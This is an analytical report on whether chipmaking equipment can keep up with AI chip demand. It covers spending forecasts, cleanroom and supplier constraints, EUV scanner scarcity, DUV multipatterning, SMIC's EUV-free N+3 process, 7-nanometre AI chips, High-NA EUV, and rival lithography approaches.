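In October 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that chipmakers would spend $116 billion in 2026 on equipment for fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers. A year later, it forecast $149 billion for 2026 and $227 billion for 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). The first forecast for 2026, made only three months before the year began, was more than a fifth lower than the second.

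| Forecaster and date | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, October 2025 | 300 mm fab equipment | 107 | 116 | 120 | 138 |
| SEMI, October 2026 | 300 mm fab equipment | 114 | 149 | – | – |
| SEMI, July 2026 | All wafer fabrication equipment | 117 | 144 | 175 | 200 |
| Lam, January 2026 | All wafer fabrication equipment | 110 | 135 | – | – |
| Lam, October 2026 | All wafer fabrication equipment | – | about 155 | over 200 | – |

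In July SEMI (2026) expected equipment spending to reach $200 billion in 2028. By October Lam expected it to exceed that amount in 2027, as did KLA, according to Chen's *KLA* (2026). In November Applied Materials forecast growth of more than 30% for 2027.

In SEMI's July forecast, spending on DRAM equipment grows by 47% between 2026 and 2028, compared with 50% for NAND and 34% for logic. NAND uses relatively little lithography, so its faster growth lowers the industry's average lithography intensity, whatever happens in logic fabs.

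Growth in spending overstates growth in the amount of equipment because prices are also rising. Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports higher prices on both new and existing products. If spending rises by 29%, from $155 billion to $200 billion, and prices rise by 5%, chipmakers get about 23% more equipment. Some of that equipment replaces older machines or goes to fabs that make simpler chips.

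Archer also mentioned a rule of thumb that $100 billion of spending on AI data centres leads to about $10 billion of equipment sales. A one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion by common estimates, so it would lead to about $5 billion of equipment sales. At 2.2 new EUV scanners per gigawatt, the scanners would account for about $0.6 billion of that, or 13%, which is close to EUV's share of spending across the industry.

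### Cleanrooms were the main limit in 2026

In 2026 toolmakers complained more about a lack of finished fab buildings to ship equipment to than about their own factories. In February Applied Materials called cleanroom space a key factor in the pace of investment and expected its equipment sales to grow by more than 20% that year. By November it expected growth of more than 40%, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

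New fabs explain little of that increase, because they take more than nine months to build. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said customers had fitted more machines into their existing cleanrooms and brought some projects forward. Machines that use floor space more efficiently also helped. One Applied epitaxy system takes up 20% less cleanroom space than the company's earlier products, and Lam advertises that its newest etcher processes up to 50% more wafers in the same floor area. In some product lines, a limit that looked firm in January therefore rose by several tens of percent, which is a reason to treat similar statements about 2027 with care.

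Chipmakers are adding fab space. *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러* (박, 2026) reports that SEMI counts 13 new fabs or production lines starting up or making their first wafers in 2026, and 23 in 2027. SEMI expects spending on fab construction to rise from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $63.3 billion in 2027 and $68.4 billion in 2028. Lam counts ten new fabs by top-tier chipmakers during 2027. *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains "Much Higher Than Supply"* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November Applied still named cleanroom capacity as a limit, even though it was tracking more than 20 fab ramps and line expansions for 2027.

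### Shortages and expansion at the toolmakers

Parts shortages first appeared in the autumn. Lam said its December-quarter revenue forecast of $8.6 billion would have been a bit higher without them. An analyst suggested the shortages had reduced it by $300 million to $400 million, about 4%, but Bettinger would not confirm that. Archer said the shortages were nothing like those of the pandemic and that Lam would catch up "very shortly".

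He gave the plausible explanation that Lam's sales of some products, such as machines for advanced packaging, are growing much faster than the company as a whole, and the suppliers of parts for those products have to keep pace. Lam did not name the parts, but several toolmakers depend on the same specialist suppliers. VAT, a Swiss company, makes around three-quarters of the vacuum valves in chipmaking equipment, and a few firms supply most of the gas controllers and radio-frequency generators. A shortage at one of these suppliers could slow production of deposition, etch and lithography equipment at the same time.

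Toolmakers are expanding quickly. Applied is hiring and training staff so that by 2028 it can build twice as many systems per quarter as in mid-2026. It has opened a plant in Singapore, has nearly doubled its manufacturing space over several years, and is planning the next expansion for 2030. Its largest customers now give it forecasts for the next eight quarters, which makes it easier to order parts early.

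Lam added 1,900 employees in one quarter, an increase of about 8%, and planned to start up a second factory in Malaysia in the second half of 2026, according to MarketBeat. It is expanding with capital spending of only 4% to 5% of revenue, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Etch and deposition machines are made largely of parts bought from suppliers, and a new assembly hall doesn't need anything like Zeiss's measuring chambers.

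There is less evidence on the other suppliers. In the spring, KLA expected its inspection and metrology sales to grow by more than 20% in 2026, according to Allmind's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). Applied later forecast growth of over 50% for its own, much smaller business in this field. Inspection machines contain special optics and light sources, so KLA probably can't expand as fast as Lam.

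Tokyo Electron has to deliver about one track for each new scanner. ASML's plans for EUV and immersion alone imply an increase from 195 scanners in 2026 to about 255 in 2027. Tokyo Electron makes its tracks mainly at one site in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where an earthquake in April 2016 stopped production for more than a week.

Chipmakers may come to depend on tracks a little less. Lam sells a system that deposits resist from a gas instead of spreading it as a liquid, and memory makers already use it with low-NA scanners to produce HBM in volume. Lam says the resist needs a 10% lower dose in High-NA exposures. If the same saving applied to the earlier example of an NXE:3800E running at 60 millijoules per square centimetre, throughput would rise from 153 to 164 wafers an hour. Across many scanners, that 7% gain would add as much capacity as several new machines a year.

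### Which machine runs out first

The scarcest class of machine limits how much new capacity chipmakers can add, just as the scarcest part limits how many scanners can be built. Sales growth does not show which class is scarcest, because chipmakers buy machines in roughly fixed proportions. If EUV scanners limit new lines to 30% growth, makers of etchers will also grow by about 30%, however much spare capacity they have. A better test is whether a maker could deliver more machines if orders rose. That depends on how much growth it has planned for, how long buyers wait, and whether another company sells a substitute.

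Toolmakers rarely publish lead times, so those in the table are rough estimates for a busy market.

| Class | Planned or expected growth | Lead time | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV scanners | 30% a year in units to 2028 | Over a year | None |
| Deposition and etch | Applied's capacity doubles by 2028 | 4 to 9 months | Rival makers for most steps |
| Resist coating and developing | No figure; must match scanners | 6 to 9 months | Very few |
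| Inspection and metrology | Over 20% (KLA) and over 50% (Applied) in 2026 | 6 to 12 months | For some steps |
| EUV mask inspection | No figure | Over a year | Slower methods |
| Multi-beam mask writers | No figure | Over a year | NuFlare |

Under current plans, EUV is not the slowest-growing type of equipment. ASML's output of low-NA scanners would rise by 69% from 2026 to 2028, and because new models are faster, the wafer capacity it adds each year would roughly double. Applied's capacity also doubles. If each wafer needed 10% more EUV exposures and 25% more deposition and etch steps, the number of wafers that each year's new equipment could process would grow by a factor of about 1.8 for EUV and 1.6 for Applied's tools.

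Lead times and substitutes reverse that order. A chipmaker that finds itself short of etchers in mid-2027 can have more running in 2028, whereas a scanner ordered then would expose few production wafers before 2029. The chipmaker can also buy etchers from a rival supplier, although it must first qualify the new machine for each step, which can take months.

Deposition and etch makers could also send other customers some of the equipment they now sell to China. China accounted for 35% of Lam's revenue in the September quarter and 26% of Applied's system and service sales in the quarter before. Applied expects China's share to be under 25% in 2027. If it redirected half of that, its other customers would get about a sixth more equipment. Only some of these machines could be redirected, because many are set up for older processes and the buyers have contracts. ASML can't do the same with EUV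 scanners, because export rules already keep them out of China.

In 2027, a shortage of EUV scanners will probably limit new capacity at chipmakers with a new fab, and a shortage of floor space will limit it at those without one. In 2028, EUV scanners are the most likely limit. Fabs that open during 2027 will ease the shortage of space, most other toolmakers will have had time to respond, and ASML has said that its planned output will fall short of demand in both years.

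Tracks and inspection machines are the most likely exceptions, because each has one dominant supplier and public evidence about that supplier's capacity is poor. Shared parts such as valves are a smaller risk. Lam expected its shortages to end within months, so its deliveries provide an early check. If it is still postponing shipments in mid-2027, the estimate for 2028 should give more weight to deposition and etch.

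## Making advanced chips with fewer EUV exposures: multipatterning and older nodes

If EUV scanners limit new capacity in 2028, chipmakers could use DUV immersion scanners for some layers now printed with EUV, or make AI chips on older nodes that need little or no EUV. Both are technically possible. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2018, used only DUV scanners, and Nvidia chose it for the A100, its main AI accelerator of 2020.

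### Double and quadruple patterning

Engineers describe dense patterns by their pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. An immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nanometres can print lines and gaps of 38 nanometres each, a pitch of 76 nanometres, but any smaller pitch requires multipatterning.

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. The fab prints every second line and etches it into a hard mask, a tough film that preserves the pattern. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches again, which halves the pitch to 38 nanometres. LELE's weakness is that the two exposures must align precisely. If the second lands 3 nanometres off, gaps that should all be 19 nanometres wide alternate between 16 and 22.

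Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets the same pitch from a single exposure:

1. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 76 nanometres and etches them into a film. These are the core lines.
2. It deposits a second film of even thickness over the tops and sides of the core lines.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the flat surfaces but leaves the film standing on the sides.
4. It removes the core lines. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain for each one, at a pitch of 38 nanometres.
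5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

If the fab uses the resulting lines as new core lines and repeats steps 2 to 5, the pitch halves again, to 19 nanometres. This is called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). The film's thickness sets the distance between lines, so misalignment can't shift one line relative to the next, although uneven film can.

Spacers form only long parallel lines, but a chip's wiring consists of short segments, so the fab needs more exposures to cut the lines. If the cuts are too close together for one immersion exposure, the fab has to split them among several masks.

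### One wiring layer with and without EUV

In 2017 imec, a Belgian research institute, described three ways to print a wiring layer with a 32-nanometre pitch. The etch counts below are derived from that description and are approximate, because fabs can combine some steps.

| Method | Immersion exposures | EUV exposures | Spacer depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
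| SAQP lines, cuts with EUV | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| SAQP lines, cuts with immersion | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Avoiding EUV on this layer takes four immersion exposures, two spacer depositions and about ten extra etches. The middle method saves no EUV exposures compared with the first. imec studied it because a single EUV exposure could not yet reliably print both the lines and the small gaps between their ends.

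The extra steps raise costs less than one might expect from their number. imec expected the middle method, with EUV also printing the vertical connections between wiring levels, to cost 20% less than immersion alone, and one EUV exposure for each wiring layer to save another 3%. An article on the industry site SemiWiki disputes that EUV is cheaper. It calculates from 2021 cost estimates that two immersion litho-etch passes cost much less than one EUV exposure, and that four cost less than two EUV exposures. Both estimates could be right if immersion is cheaper where two passes are enough but more expensive on layers that need quadruple patterning and three cut masks. In a shortage, a chipmaker would care less about cost than about getting the machines.

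Time and yield are more serious problems. Suppose a fab replaces one EUV exposure with four immersion exposures on each of ten layers, which adds 30 exposures per wafer. By a common rule of thumb, each exposure and the steps around it take 1 to 1.5 days, so every wafer would spend 30 to 45 more days in the fab. If each added exposure and its etches ruined 0.5% of the chips, the fab would lose 14% of them (1 − 0.995³⁰). At 1%, it would lose 26%. Longer processing also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer to learn whether a change worked.

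Alignment remains a risk even with self-aligned lines, because the cuts must land on the right lines. Imec's process allowed a cut to land up to 8 nanometres from its ideal position, and the expected error was already about 6 nanometres with a single EUV mask for all the cuts. With three immersion masks, each mask has its own alignment error.

### What SMIC has made for Huawei

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the most advanced chips now produced without EUV. The Dutch government, under US pressure, has kept ASML from exporting EUV scanners to China since 2019, and the restrictions have covered some advanced DUV scanners since 2023, according to 박 and 황 (2026) in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*.

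SMIC makes the Kirin 9030, a phone processor designed by Huawei, on its newest process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut the chip open and took the measurements described in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* The lowest wiring level has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is consistent with SAQP. The next two levels, at 38 and 40 nanometres, are consistent with SADP and are right at its limit. N+3 fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7-nanometre technology that uses some EUV.

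The measurements don't support calling N+3 a 5-nanometre process, as some reports do. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also finds it significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus describes a similar mistake in 2025 about Huawei's Kirin X90, which turned out to be a 7-nanometre chip. Ahmad and Wagner think a successor to N+3 could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre node without EUV. It would need SAQP on another wiring level and probably on a third, and would take longer to develop than N+3 did.

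Comparing density alone also makes N+3 look better than it is, because it leaves out power efficiency. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple's core is therefore 5.4 times as efficient, although part of the gap comes from Huawei's core design and Apple's use of newer nodes.

No reliable figure for N+3's yield is public. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring pitch. An older Korean press report, reposted on SemiWiki, forecast a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process and prices 50% above TSMC's. The report predates production, so it is weak evidence of what SMIC achieves now.

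Estimates of volume differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put China's output of such wafers at under 20,000 in early 2026, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Installed machines running below capacity could explain part of the gap. Even SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026 is only about a third of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity.

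Other Chinese fabs are starting to use the same methods. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. Hua Hong is expected to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC also had enough customers to run at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter while raising prices, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

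More 7-nanometre wafers would not immediately give China many more AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, limited by high-bandwidth memory rather than logic.

### How far DUV could stretch the EUV fleet

Chipmakers that already own EUV scanners could move only the coarsest EUV layers to immersion scanners and keep EUV for the finest. If they moved four of the 20 EUV exposures in a 3-nanometre process, the same EUV scanners could support 25% more wafers (20 ÷ 16).

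In the earlier example of a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month, moving four layers from EUV to immersion scanners would free 2.4 million EUV exposures a year, as many as 2.6 new NXE:3800Es would make. If replacing each EUV exposure took four immersion exposures, the fab would need about seven more immersion scanners, each making 1.4 million exposures a year. If two exposures were enough on these coarser layers, it would need three or four.

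ASML's immersion output could make up for only a modest shortage of EUV scanners. Suppose customers want 100 low-NA EUV scanners in 2027 and get 85. Replacing the missing 15 would take about 40 immersion scanners at the four-to-one ratio, almost a quarter of the roughly 170 that ASML already plans to make that year to meet existing demand. Replacing all 85 would take about 224, more than its entire planned output.

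Each extra immersion scanner also needs a track, etch and deposition machines, and cleanroom space. In a full building, the new machines would have to displace others. If the additional steps raised the floor space needed per wafer by 20%, the building would produce 17% fewer wafers. Multipatterning therefore suits a chipmaker with spare floor space and too few EUV scanners, but in 2026 more chipmakers were short of floor space than of EUV scanners.

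Changing a process already in production is also slow. The chipmaker must develop and qualify the new steps, and customers may need new masks or even revised designs, because spacers restrict the shapes and spacing of lines. Limiting EUV use while designing a new node would be easier, but the chipmaker would have to make that decision years before the chips are needed.

### The case for AI chips at 7 nanometres

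The alternative is to avoid EUV processes and make AI chips on existing 7-nanometre lines. Dwarkesh Patel put this idea to Dylan Patel in March 2026, comparing Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, with the B100, made on a 4-nanometre process. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second (312 teraflops) in the 16-bit format FP16, and he put the B100 at a little over 1,000 teraflops. On these figures the B100 is about three times as fast, but part of that gain comes from better design, which a new 7-nanometre chip could copy. He guessed that the world's fabs could process about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, perhaps enough for another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

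Dylan Patel answered that raw speed in one format is a poor comparison. Nvidia built the A100 for 16-bit numbers and later chips for 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Large models also run across many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran each copy of its model on 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A less dense chip holds less of the model, so more data has to cross the slower links. He said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B100, outperforms the preceding Hopper generation by about 20 times on two Chinese models when each user receives 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Raw speed alone would suggest a gain of only two or three times.

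The 20-fold gap cannot measure how much performance is lost by using an older node because, as Patel pointed out, Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same node. By Nvidia's specifications, Hopper's H100 performs 989 teraflops in a 16-bit format on one large die. Blackwell's B200 performs 2,250 on two, or 1,125 per die, only 14% more. Most of the 20-fold gain must come from other improvements, such as faster memory, better software, and racks that connect 72 GPUs by fast links, compared with the usual eight in a Hopper server. The fixed speed of 100 tokens a second probably widens the gap too, because an older system close to its maximum speed can serve very few users at once.

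A company designing a new 7-nanometre chip could use many of these improvements. It could join several dies in one package, as Huawei did with its Ascend AI chips, and connect many packages in a rack. The 20-fold figure is therefore a good argument against making more A100s and running them in their original servers, but a much weaker one against making new chips on older production lines. Patel's point about slow links still applies, because a rack of less dense chips has to move more data between dies.

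For new wafers, the relevant comparison is with the 3-nanometre Rubin. It has about 168 billion transistors per die, compared with 54 billion for the A100, so a modern 7-nanometre design would start with about a third of Rubin's transistors. Patel put Rubin at about 5,000 teraflops in FP16, or 2,500 per die, which is eight times as much as the A100. Using 7 nanometres instead of 3 would therefore plausibly cut compute per wafer by a factor of three to eight, before counting the added overhead of moving data.

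At that rate, 150,000 7-nanometre wafers a month would be equivalent to about 19,000 to 50,000 3-nanometre wafers, or 10% to 28% of the 3-nanometre capacity that TSMC plans for the end of 2026. Actual gains would be smaller, because those lines already make other products that AI companies would have to displace.

Memory could erase the EUV saving from using 7-nanometre chips. By Patel's figures, DRAM accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV exposures needed for each gigawatt of Rubin chips. Rubin draws roughly 2,000 watts, compared with the A100's 400, but does about three times as much FP16 work per watt. If 7-nanometre chips were as efficient as the A100 and had as much memory per gigawatt as Rubin, it would take about three gigawatts of them to match one gigawatt of Rubin. Their memory alone would need about 2.4 million EUV exposures, more than Rubin needs for logic and memory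 together. DRAM made entirely with DUV, such as Micron's 1b generation, would avoid those exposures, but the data centres would still need three times the power.

Despite his objections, Patel thought chipmakers might turn to 7-nanometre chips if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power. That would make sense if EUV capacity for logic chips were scarce while memory, packaging and electricity were not, but so far memory has been scarce too.

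### High-NA: fewer exposures on a dearer scanner

Chipmakers can also save low-NA exposures by using High-NA scanners. Intel tested this on a wiring layer for its 14A node, replacing three low-NA exposures, in a process of about 40 steps, with one High-NA exposure (Patel and Koch, 2025, *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*). IBM's data suggest the High-NA version takes about half as many steps.

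Whether High-NA saves money depends on how many low-NA exposures it replaces. A High-NA scanner costs over $400 million, about twice as much as a low-NA one, according to TechInsights. IBM estimated that one High-NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as one low-NA exposure, but that a process with four low-NA exposures costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass. High-NA is therefore cheaper when it replaces three or four exposures, but probably not when it replaces two. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*, low-NA double patterning can also use a lower dose if each exposure prints a loose pattern, which makes each pass faster. By Patel and Koch's count, High-NA saves money on only a few of the roughly 100 layers at 14A.

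Whether High-NA scanners increase total chip output depends on how many low-NA scanners ASML and Zeiss could build with the capacity that one High-NA scanner requires. At its specified 175 wafers an hour, a High-NA scanner does the work of 2.3 NXE:3800Es on a layer where it replaces three exposures (3 × 175 ÷ 230), and of 1.5 where it replaces two. If ASML and Zeiss could build three low-NA scanners instead, those would give chipmakers more patterning capacity. If they could build only two, the High-NA scanner would give more on the finest layers.

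Intel now sells some Panther Lake laptop processors with High-NA layers, and their yields match those from low-NA scanners, according to ASML. By September 2026, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA scanners, up from 30,000 in early 2025, although the later figure includes tool tests and research. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has also kept a low-NA alternative for its 14A process in case High-NA disappoints.

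TSMC's position on High-NA EUV changed during 2026. In April its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said TSMC had no current plans to adopt the machines and called them "very, very expensive", according to The Edge Singapore. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, said TSMC had bought High-NA scanners for research and that only cost kept them out of production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026). By September TSMC intended to use them in volume production from 2030, according to ASML (2026). The A13 and A12 processes that TSMC plans for 2029 are not expected to need High-NA, so its AI chips will depend on low-NA scanners for the rest of the decade.

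High-NA also suits large AI chips poorly, because its optics cover only 429 square millimetres at a time and the biggest AI dies are almost twice that size. A chipmaker has to print each half of such a die separately and join the patterns where they meet, a process called stitching. Intel offers design tools for stitching, but Patel and Koch doubted whether chip designers would accept stitched dies. The larger masks planned for 2033 would remove the need for stitching, and ASML and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line by 2031.

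DRAM dies are small enough to avoid stitching, and DRAM makers plan to adopt High-NA sooner. 박 and 황 report that Samsung and SK Hynix both aim to use it in DRAM production in 2028. If one High-NA exposure replaced two of the five low-NA exposures on each DRAM wafer, a gigawatt of AI chips would need 340,000 fewer low-NA exposures, or 17% of the total. If production starts in 2028, little of that reduction would probably occur before 2029.

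## Rival lithography technologies: nanoimprint, X-ray, new light sources and China's EUV programme

Chipmakers that use multipatterning, older nodes or High-NA EUV still depend on scanners that come mostly from ASML. Four other approaches could print wafers without an ASML scanner: nanoimprint, X-ray lithography, electron-beam writing and a Chinese EUV machine. Free-electron lasers would replace only the scanner's light source, and directed self-assembly would improve patterns that a scanner has already printed. Both could increase the output of ASML's scanners but not their number.

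A new technology begins to matter for AI compute when it can match the output of about ten new low-NA scanners. That is 9.2 million useful exposures a year, enough for four to five gigawatts of AI chips. This is a low threshold, since ten scanners are less than 2% of the fleet projected for the end of 2028. The technical figures below are the developers' own, and none comes from volume chip production. The dates are estimates.

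| Technology | Smallest feature | Alignment | Defects | Wafers per hour | Earliest meaningful capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint (Canon) | 14 nm | 4 nm | About 1 per cm² on a 2015–16 pilot machine | 90 | 2030–31 in DRAM, mid-2030s in logic |
| X-ray (Substrate) | Similar to ASML's best EUV | No verified figure | No verified figure | No verified figure | Mid-2030s |
| Free-electron laser (xLight) | 6.8 nm | Set by the scanner | Set by the scanner | 30–40% more than today | About 2032 |
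| Multi-beam electron writing | – | – | – | 12 (a Russian project's goal) | Late 2030s |
| China's EUV scanner | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | Mid-2030s |

### EUV's development time as a yardstick

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019, according to Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a Reuters report from December 2025.

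| Year | Milestone | Years before commercial chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Researchers project the first patterns | 30 or more |
| 2001 | ASML's first working prototype | 18 |
| 2006 | First machines that expose a full-size chip pattern | 13 |
| 2008 | AMD and IBM make a test chip with one EUV layer | 11 |
| 2017 | First scanner model for volume production | 2 |
| 2019 | First commercial chips | 0 |

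Chipmakers had bought 55 EUV scanners by the end of 2019, so meaningful capacity arrived at the same time as the first commercial chips made with EUV. If a rival with a full-field test machine today took as long as ASML did, it would reach the same point in 2039.

There are good reasons to expect rival technologies to take less time than EUV did. A weak light source delayed EUV by most of a decade. Nanoimprint avoids that problem, and a Chinese team can approach it knowing which solution worked. Anyone who uses 13.5-nanometre light can also use the resists, masks and inspection methods that the industry developed for ASML's scanners. Money is easier to find too. ASML spent €6 billion over 17 years, or about €350 million a year, which a government or a large AI company could easily exceed. AI tools may also shorten the design work, although engineers still have to run a machine for thousands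 of hours to learn which parts wear out.

High-NA EUV suggests a limit to how much time these advantages save. ASML agreed to fund Zeiss's work on the optics in 2016, and Intel's first High-NA processor reached volume production in July 2026. The two most experienced companies in the field took ten years to bring an improved version of a working machine into volume production. Getting from a full-field test machine to commercial chips in six or seven years, half the time EUV took, would be fast for a newcomer.

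### Nanoimprint

Canon's machine prints by contact. An inkjet places droplets of liquid resist on one rectangle of the wafer, and the machine presses a mask into them "like a stamp" (Canon, 2026). The liquid fills the grooves in the mask, ultraviolet light hardens it, and the machine lifts the mask off. The finest printable feature depends on the mask and not on a wavelength, so the machine needs neither an EUV source nor Zeiss's mirrors. But the pattern on the mask must be the same size as on the wafer, whereas the pattern on a low-NA EUV mask is four times larger, so mask makers have to draw much finer lines.

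Canon launched the machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, in October 2023. It prints lines as narrow as 14 nanometres, which Canon equates with the 5-nanometre node, according to *Canon announces alternative to EUV litho for writing 5nm circuitry* (2023). The 14-nanometre line width is close to the 13 nanometres of a low-NA scanner. The machine's alignment is weaker, at 4 nanometres or better by Canon's specification, while Patel puts the requirement for advanced chips at roughly 3.

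Defects are a more serious obstacle, because a particle caught between mask and wafer can damage the mask, which then prints the same flaw again and again. Canon's pilot machine of 2015 and 2016 left about one defect per square centimetre and wore out a mask in fewer than 100 wafers, according to Patsnap, a patent-data company. If defects fall at random and each one ruins a chip, then:

share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

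At one defect per square centimetre, about half of DRAM chips with an area of 0.7 square centimetres would survive a single nanoimprint layer, but only one in 3,000 AI processors with an area of 8 square centimetres would. Canon would need to reduce defects to about one per wafer to lose just 1% of those processors on each layer. It has probably lowered its defect rate a great deal since 2016, but its specification doesn't list one.

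Throughput looks less of a problem. The pilot machine processed 15 wafers an hour, and Canon later reported 90 wafers an hour from a cluster of several imprint stations. With the same losses as in the earlier scanner example, 17 such clusters would match the throughput of ten NXE:3800Es.

Canon's nanoimprint customers so far are research users. Its first official sale was to the Texas Institute for Electronics, which planned to use the machine for research and prototypes (van Gerven, 2024, *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*). Canon shipped the machine in September 2024 (Canon, 2024). Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash, had tested earlier Canon machines. Nanoimprint suits memory better than logic because memory chips contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. However, NAND makers don't use EUV, so using nanoimprint for NAND would at most free up immersion scanners.

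Using nanoimprint for DRAM would be more useful. If it replaced one of the five EUV exposures on each DRAM wafer, a gigawatt of AI chips would need 8.5% fewer EUV exposures. A DRAM maker that began qualifying the machine in 2027 might use it in volume by 2030 or 2031, but none has announced such a plan. Other recent work on nanoimprint is less relevant to AI chips. Canon has adapted the technique to flatten wafers. According to *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026), the Chinese startup Prinano claims to have made photonic chips, which guide light, on 200-millimetre wafers at a tenth of the usual cost. Those chips have coarser features and far fewer layers than a processor.

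### X-ray lithography

The American startup Substrate uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light and can in principle print finer features. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s, but they struggled to make accurate masks, and optical scanners improved faster than they had expected.

Substrate came out of secrecy in October 2025. It promises resolution good enough for 2-nanometre chips at a tenth of the cost of EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. The company says it has demonstrated the method at US national laboratories and in San Francisco, and it published images of finished patterns. Reuters could not verify the images, according to Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*. Even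 genuine images of a small area would show little about alignment across a wafer, defects or speed.

X-rays would need a higher dose than EUV light because they deliver fewer photons for the same energy. They also knock faster electrons loose in the resist, which can blur the pattern.

Substrate plans to use its machines in its own fabs rather than sell them, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. This means it doesn't have to persuade TSMC to risk a production line on a new tool. But it would have to develop a complete chipmaking process, which Intel and Samsung have struggled to do despite decades of experience, and buy the same etchers and deposition machines as other chipmakers. The $100 million it has raised is less than a third of what ASML spent on EUV in an average year. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, scorned the press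 coverage of a company with "no product for sale".

Cheaper lithography would not help much with the present shortage. If lithography makes up 30% of the cost of a wafer, cutting it by 90% lowers the total by 27%, but AI companies already pay far more than that to get extra wafers. The shortage is of machines, and Substrate has published no plan for how many it could build. It would need a full-field machine very soon to contribute before the mid-2030s. Another startup, Inversion Semiconductor, is also developing accelerator-based X-ray lithography (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*).

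### Free-electron lasers

xLight, a Californian company chaired by the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to use an accelerator to feed ASML's own scanners. A free-electron laser sends electrons at nearly the speed of light between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side and emit light, and the light pushes the electrons into bunches that emit in step, which makes the beam far brighter. Mirrors would then split the beam among several scanners, which would no longer need their tin-plasma sources.

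Published figures differ on how many scanners one laser would supply. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a presentation by xLight's chief executive, Kelez, shows six low-NA and four High-NA scanners. In *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab*, xLight promises four times as much light for up to 12 scanners. Van Gerven (2025), in *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*, describes a concept with 20 or more.

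In the earlier example of an NXE:3800E running at 60 millijoules per square centimetre, quadrupling the light source's power would only double output, from 153 wafers an hour to 307, because loading and alignment would take as long as before. ASML's 1,000-watt source, planned for 2031, would raise output to 230, so xLight's advantage over that source is about a third. At 30 millijoules the advantage falls to a fifth, and the mask stage would have to move at more than 6 metres a second to achieve it. Kelez's slides also mark part of the productivity gain as requiring a scanner upgrade. Gelsinger claims a smaller gain of 30% to 40% more wafers, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* (2026).

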